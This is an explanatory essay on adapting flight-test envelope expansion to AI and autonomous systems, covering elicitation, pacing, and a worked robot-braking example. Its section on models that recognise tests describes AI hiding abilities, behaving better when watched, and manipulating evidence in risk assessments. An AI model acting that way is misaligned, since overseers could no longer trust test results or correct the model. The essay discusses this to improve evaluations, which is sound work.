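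Many important abilities also can't be tested by having a computer check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations for METR, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single capability score would not show the gap between these tasks and ones a computer can check. The gap matters for pacing because fully automated AI research would need this kind of judgement, for example to choose a promising research direction.

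### Weak prompts and models that recognise a test

A poor test result can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Better instructions, tools or extra training can all improve a model's performance, and researchers call the attempt to find its upper limit elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating what models can do. A weak prompt is like weak excitation in a flutter test, because either can produce a small response that makes the system look safer than it is.

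Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. A tester who tries it ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no successes. Someone who steals the model and tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by counting a model as dangerous if it could gain the ability through further work costing less than 1 percent of its original training cost. Testers can also count a failure as a success when the remaining obstacle looks easy to remove.

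Flutter engineers can measure how hard they shook the wing, but AI testers have no equivalent way to measure elicitation, the process of bringing out a model's abilities. They can still check whether their methods bring out an ability that they know a model has. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

The comparison with flutter fails if the model can tell that it is being tested, because a wing responds the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than it does in ordinary use. If a model misbehaved in 1 percent of real tasks but recognised 90 percent of tests and behaved well in those, a thousand tests would reveal about one failure instead of ten. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal a failure.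 The formula used to calculate an upper limit on the X-62A's failure rate is valid only if test flights resemble later ones, and this model's tests wouldn't resemble its ordinary use. A larger buffer below the danger threshold wouldn't help much, since the model could hide any amount of its ability.

Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Testers can respond by making tests harder to tell apart from real work, training a model directly on a task to bring out what it may be hiding, or looking for signs of deception in its internal activity. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it finds a danger only after the model is in use, so it is better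 suited to faults that people can still correct.

### How much time a pause buys

The case for pacing is that safety work takes time, and some of it can't start until researchers have a model to study. A pause also lets a company fix a known weakness before the next model makes it more dangerous. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

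Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the next training run can start with better methods. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to protect the model from theft, since this benefit doesn't depend on slowing the whole field.

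Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. It can leak to other companies during a pause, or produce a sudden jump when the pause ends. The jump is the greater problem for a build-up approach, because it combines several small steps into one large one. Larsen and colleagues still expect a pause to help unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would also limit research into better training methods so that less progress accumulates. Companies could also lift a limit gradually.

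Lifland doubts that any of this is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how close researchers are to reliable alignment. A modest slowdown by American companies might be enough if the remaining problems would take a year or two to solve, but not if they would take ten.

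Any agreement would also need proof that companies had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic made this point in June 2026, and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company genuinely wanted to slow down. Embedded evaluators could provide some of this proof, but they may not be able to publish all of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data and let them share their main conclusions about risk. But it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers move faster.

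## Extending the proved range of a verified AI system

A verified system suits envelope expansion better than a general-purpose AI model does, because its proof has stated assumptions. The limits of that proof take the place of the predicted physical limit that a flight-test crew works towards. At each test point, engineers have to check whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

### Eight steps

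The practices of flight-test teams, and the accidents in which those practices failed, suggest a procedure:

1. Declare the new range in writing and name the person who approves it.
2. Run the proof again for the whole of the new range. If it fails, shrink the range or change the system.
3. List every assumption in the proof that nobody has measured in the new range.
4. Choose test points that check those assumptions, and put the least dangerous first.
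5. Write down the stop criteria, including one for any result that contradicts an assumption.
6. Test with a fallback that doesn't depend on the assumptions under test.
7. Compare each result with its prediction before going on to the next point.
8. Prove the system again with the measured values, or withdraw to the old range.

The proof comes before the tests because it takes few resources and can rule out a range without risk. A successful proof shows only that the mathematics works for the numbers the engineers put in, so they use the list of unmeasured assumptions to see which of those numbers to check. The written declaration guards against extending the range without saying so. It would have made it obvious that MCAS needed a new safety assessment when Boeing extended it to low speed.

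### A robot that must stop within two metres

Take an invented warehouse robot that must stop within 2.0 metres of detecting an obstacle. Its stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.3v + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed in metres a second, 0.3 is its reaction time in seconds, and a is its braking in metres per second squared. The robot has worked at up to 1.0 metre a second, and the warehouse wants to double that. The proof assumes that a is at least 2.0 at every speed. At 2.0 metres a second the distance comes to 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres, so the proof goes through.

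The engineers then list what they have not measured above the old speed, including braking and reaction time. Reaction time is on the list because a faster robot's camera takes more blurred pictures, so the software may need longer to recognise an obstacle. Errors in braking and reaction time can be dangerous together even if each would be harmless alone. At 2.0 metres per second, the robot would stop in 1.85 metres if braking were only 1.6 metres per second squared, and in 1.8 metres if the reaction time were 0.4 seconds. With both errors, it would need 2.05 metres.

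The team chooses test points at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres a second. It will end the tests if the robot takes more than 1.8 metres to stop, if measured braking falls below 2.0, or if a speed or distance sensor fails. The fallback is to use a light foam block as the obstacle, with ten metres of empty floor behind it. An emergency brake on the same wheels would be a poor fallback, because a slippery floor would weaken both brakes.

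| Speed (m/s) | Braking assumed | Braking measured | Stop predicted | Actual stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.55 m | 0.55 m |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.01 m | 1.11 m |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | Not tested (1.4 if the trend continues) | 1.60 m | Not tested (2.03 m if the trend continues) |

At 1.5 metres a second the robot stops safely, with almost 0.9 metres to spare, but the braking assumption is false, so the proof no longer applies at this speed. A team that checked only the specification would record a pass and go on to 2.0 metres a second, where the robot will need 2.03 metres to stop if braking keeps falling at the same rate. The mismatch criterion stops the expansion before the robot violates its specification.

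Two readings are weak evidence of a trend. If the second was wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the estimate of braking at 2.0 metres a second would range from 1.3 to 1.5, and the stopping distance from 2.14 down to 1.93 metres. The team can't tell from this whether the robot would pass, but it doesn't need to, because a broken assumption is enough to stop the tests.

The engineers next look for the cause. The motor, which also does the braking, may be weaker at high speed, or the tyres may be slipping. Slipping is easy to check for, because the wheels will turn more slowly than the robot's speed over the floor implies. The cause matters because a weak motor will behave much the same in every aisle, while slipping depends on the floor and could be worse in a dusty aisle than in the test hall.

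When the engineers prove the system again, they have to limit the proof to speeds at which they have measured braking. Suppose they replace the braking figure of 2.0 in the proof with 1.6, slightly below the lowest they measured. At 2.0 metres a second, the full speed that the warehouse wanted, the formula now gives a stopping distance of 1.85 metres, so the proof succeeds. But nobody has measured braking at that speed, and the trend suggests the figure there would be 1.4. The new proof therefore also has to assume a speed of no more than 1.5 metres a second. With both assumptions, the robot stops within about 1.15 metres, and the warehouse gets half the speed increase it asked for.

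To go further, the team needs a corrected prediction, a new mismatch criterion based on it, and a shorter step. If braking could fall at most twice as fast as it did between the first two points, the robot would stop within 1.62 metres from 1.75 metres a second, but could need up to 2.42 metres from 2.0 metres a second. SafeOpt chooses its steps in much the same way, and the result is only as reliable as the guess about how fast braking can fall.

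### From flight testing to official guidance

In December 2023, O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight-test engineer, proposed envelope expansion for AI in *The Right Stuff for AI*. Testers would start in the "heart of the envelope", as flight crews do. The envelope would limit where people may use an AI system and how it may behave there. Software could enforce these limits or at least alert operators when the system crossed them.

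O'Connor also pointed out where the comparison is weak. An AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and may keep changing if the system keeps learning. The same input can also produce different outputs, so the system may misbehave well inside its limits. O'Connor left open whether AI is inherently harder to test or whether testers just lack the instruments and decades of experience that aviation has. If the latter, the method should work better with time. O'Connor argued for trying the method but didn't say how large the steps should be or what should stop them.

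The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, is more doubtful. Its committee concluded that existing test procedures "do not translate directly" to AI, although the Air Force had some existing work to build on. The chapter "Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems" (DAF is the Department of the Air Force) explains part of the difficulty. The Air Force traditionally checks first that an aircraft is safe and meets its technical specifications, and then whether ordinary crews can carry out missions in it. It stops testing once it declares the aircraft fully operational.

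Testers can't finish with an AI model this way. The committee considers it certain that a model in service will meet conditions missing from its training data, and engineers then have to retrain it. For safety-critical systems, it wants operational tests before each substantive update goes into service, with the amount of testing depending on how much has changed. A team using the eight steps would also have to repeat them after retraining.

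The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) challenges O'Connor's comparison more directly. An aircraft's behaviour usually changes smoothly within its envelope, and engineers know the exceptions, such as the region near the speed of sound. In many machine-learning systems, a small change in input can cause a large change in output. The limits of acceptable performance then "occur intermittently throughout the parameter space of interest", and in most cases no theory predicts where. Such a system could fail in the heart of its envelope, where O'Connor would have testers begin.

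Seven months later, the Department of Defense nevertheless recommended a build-up approach in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Testers begin with single components, such as a camera and the software that detects targets in its pictures, and run them through huge numbers of simulated cases. They use the results to choose a few realistic tests, leaving out cases where the system will obviously succeed or fail. If the results of the realistic tests differ from the simulations, an assumption or a model is usually wrong. The testers correct it and repeat the simulations before adding components or widening the conditions, much as the robot's engineers stopped at 1.5 metres a second.

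The two guidebooks are compatible. Erratic behaviour makes it unsafe to assume that the neighbours of a good test point are also good, but small steps still limit the harm each surprise can do.

The department also expects people to use autonomous systems in unplanned ways. Its example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for stationary targets such as buildings. Crews worked out new techniques for using it against moving vehicles. With an autonomous system there may be no operator to adjust the technique, so testers have to show that the new use works. Users will be tempted to skip this testing if approval takes too long, which is a reason to keep the first of the eight steps quick.

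Binding rules cover less than the guidebooks do. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational tests of AI-enabled systems to continue while they are in service, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The National Academies describe the controller that beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in DARPA's simulated dogfights as a product of deep reinforcement learning, so the manual leaves out controllers like it.

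### Inputs with no natural order

The warehouse robot is an easy case, partly because speeds have a natural order. Photographs and sentences have no such order, so nobody can say which picture of a pedestrian is one small step beyond the pictures a system has already recognised. Conditions that do have an order can still be too numerous. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, opponents and teammates.

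Engineers can instead order the tasks by how much harm a failure would do. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems describes task-based certification, in which a system first qualifies for a few tasks, then for more as it passes further tests, like a human trainee. A robot might first work in an empty warehouse, then among trained staff, and finally among customers. This limits the damage from early failures. But each stage needs its own evidence, because good results among trained staff don't show that the robot will recognise a small child, just as Waymo's trips with employees didn't show that its cars would recognise a closed lane.

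Another advantage of a verified system is that its world model has to describe the surroundings in mathematical terms, and many of these, such as friction, delay and distance, can be ordered. However, a single number can cover many conditions that have no natural order. The robot's proof relies on it detecting every obstacle from at least 2.0 metres away, including glass doors, dark clothing and pallets hanging from a forklift. Testers can measure the detection distance for every kind of obstacle they think of, but may overlook a dangerous one. It is often easier to restrict the robot to areas where the staff control what can be on the floor.

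### Failures between the test points

If a robot brakes normally at 1.0 and 1.5 metres a second, engineers have good physical reasons to expect it to brake normally at 1.25. With many learned systems, they have no such reason to expect normal behaviour between tested conditions. Standard statistical test plans assume that results change continuously between test points. According to the Department of Defense, such plans therefore tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

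Random testing is a poor way to find isolated failures. If failures make up one in 100,000 of the possible inputs, 10,000 random tests have less than a 10 percent chance of hitting one. The department recommends adversarial search, in which a program uses each result to choose a next input more likely to cause a failure. This finds failures much faster, though an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none.

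Engineers can read every number in a neural network, an advantage they lack with an aircraft, and use those numbers to calculate a cap on how sharply the output can change. SafeOpt needs such a cap, but its users can rarely supply one. In a common kind of network, multiplying together the largest amplification in each layer gives a cap. Three layers that each amplify by up to 2 give a cap of 8. If the output has a safety margin of 0.4, the input can change by up to 0.05 without the output exceeding that margin. With ten such layers, the cap is 1,024 and the permitted change shrinks to about 0.0004.

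This crude product may greatly overstate the real network's sensitivity, and verification programs are used to find tighter limits. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems reports that one program, Neurify, verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Most such methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. A cap on the network's sensitivity limits only how much its commands change for a given change in the camera picture, and the picture can change completely when the robot turns a corner.

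For a large network, it is better to prove as little as possible and rely on run-time assurance. The monitor would check whether the situation was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the main controller when a validated monitor is in place. But switching between controllers can create failures that neither would have alone, so the team should make the switch itself a test point.

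### Opponents who look for the edge

Unlike the weather an aircraft flies through, thieves, hackers and enemy forces search for weaknesses in the systems they attack. Suppose a system handles a thousand inputs a day and fails on one in a million. In ordinary use it will fail about once in three years. An opponent who finds the bad input can make it fail every day, so the failure rate measured in tests is no guide to the danger from an attacker.

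A proof helps more than any number of tests in this case, because a proof that covers every input in the range holds no matter who chooses the input. The opponent then has to attack the proof's assumptions, for example by pouring oil on the warehouse floor. The team should therefore ask, for each unmeasured assumption, who could make it false and how anyone would notice. A monitor like ModelPlex could detect that the robot was slowing less than the model allows, but on a freshly oiled floor it might do so too late.

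Testers can also play the opponent. The Department of Defense recommends repeated attacks on a system during development and further attacks by dedicated teams after it enters service. It acknowledges that testers may misjudge what real opponents will do. Testers should at least have access to the proof, since a determined opponent may obtain a copy.

A model that can detect tests would be harder to test, because it could distort the results the team uses to choose its next step. The team would need a proof or a monitor that doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

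### Harm that appears after the test

The robot's engineers know within seconds whether it stopped in time. A system that recommends doses of medicine may do harm that nobody can detect for months. If the harm takes six months to appear and the number of patients doubles every month, 64 times as many patients will be relying on the system by the time doctors see the first harm.

The interval between steps should therefore match the time the slowest serious harm takes to appear. In this example, the hospital would keep the number of patients fixed for six months before adding more. It could shorten the wait by measuring something that changes earlier, as flutter engineers do with damping. For example, a blood test might reveal a wrong dose before the patient felt ill. This requires evidence that the early sign predicts the harm, which may not exist yet for a new kind of system.

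Some failures are too rare to appear during any reasonable waiting period. The Department of Defense notes that many of the most serious failures of autonomous systems happen very rarely, and recommends tests and continuous monitoring after a system enters service. This will catch some failures only after they have hurt someone, but it is still better than no longer looking for failures once the test programme ends.

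Conditions may also change after the tests. Brakes wear out, and a cleaning company may switch to a more slippery floor polish. A system that keeps learning can change even if its surroundings stay the same. The department gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change that people might barely notice. Such a vehicle might later avoid a firm dirt road that it could safely cross.

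An extension should have an expiry date, by which the team has to measure its assumptions again. If they don't, the operator returns to the old range. Worn brakes can make even the old range unsafe, so the team has to repeat some measurements there too.

### Steps that nobody can reverse

A flight-test crew that meets trouble can usually slow down to a speed it has already cleared, but a company that publishes an AI model's files can't recall the copies. AI systems that delete records, send money or give drugs can also do things nobody can undo.

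Aviation has at least one irreversible step like this, because a crew that takes off has to land. Test teams learn what they can beforehand and keep that step small. O'Connor describes how they first drive the aircraft along the ground, slowly and then fast, and often limit the first flight to a brief circuit of the airfield. Some danger remains, as Lockheed Martin found when the X-56A crashed on its first take-off with flexible wings.

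Engineers can often separate an irreversible action from the decision to take it. A payment system could start by recommending payments for clerks to make. It might then pay up to €10 by itself and later up to €100, with an hour's delay in which a clerk can cancel. If 1,000 payments could go wrong before anyone noticed, the company could lose at most €10,000 under the first limit and €100,000 under the second. This works because the losses add up gradually and the company can afford to replace the money.

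Publishing a model's files is harder to divide into small steps. The company can first offer the model through a service that it can switch off, and learn a lot from how people use it. But those results describe the model with the company's safeguards in place, and anyone who has the files can remove those safeguards. Outside testers could try the unprotected model under supervision, which is more realistic, though a few testers won't try everything that thousands of strangers will. The company has to make the final decision without a build-up. Because it won't be able to correct a mistake, it should demand stronger evidence than for a reversible step with the same estimated risk.

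### Specifications that leave something out

Suppose the warehouse repairs the brakes so that the robot brakes at 2.0 metres per second squared at every speed. It now stops within 1.6 metres when travelling at 2.0 metres per second, every assumption is true, and the proof is valid. Then someone steps out one metre in front of it. The robot would have stopped in 0.55 metres at the old speed, but at the new speed it covers 0.6 metres before it starts to brake, and hits the person at about 1.5 metres per second.

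The robot has met its specification, which allows it 2.0 metres. The old speed limit had been protecting people who stepped out at close range, but nobody had written this down. An omission that was harmless in the old range can become dangerous in the new one, and a proof can't reveal the omission because it uses the same specification. A team that extends the range therefore has to review the specification too, and ask which unlisted hazards the old limits prevented.

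A specification can also reward the wrong thing. The Department of Defense gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only the detection of attacks, the developers will train a system that gives too many false alarms. If the detector took a sample every minute and raised a false alarm on one in a thousand, soldiers would have to put on protective suits about ten times a week and would probably start to ignore the alarm. The department wants testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise and compare it with what commanders need.

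Realistic trials with ordinary users catch some of what a specification leaves out. O'Connor points to the US military standard for flying qualities, which covers how an aircraft behaves with a pilot at the controls as well as how it behaves alone. Warehouse staff would probably notice that the faster robot came too close to them, even if every reading was within its limits. They need the right to stop a test, as anyone on a flight-test team can, without having to name the rule the robot has broken. The engineers can work out afterwards what distance or speed the specification should have included.
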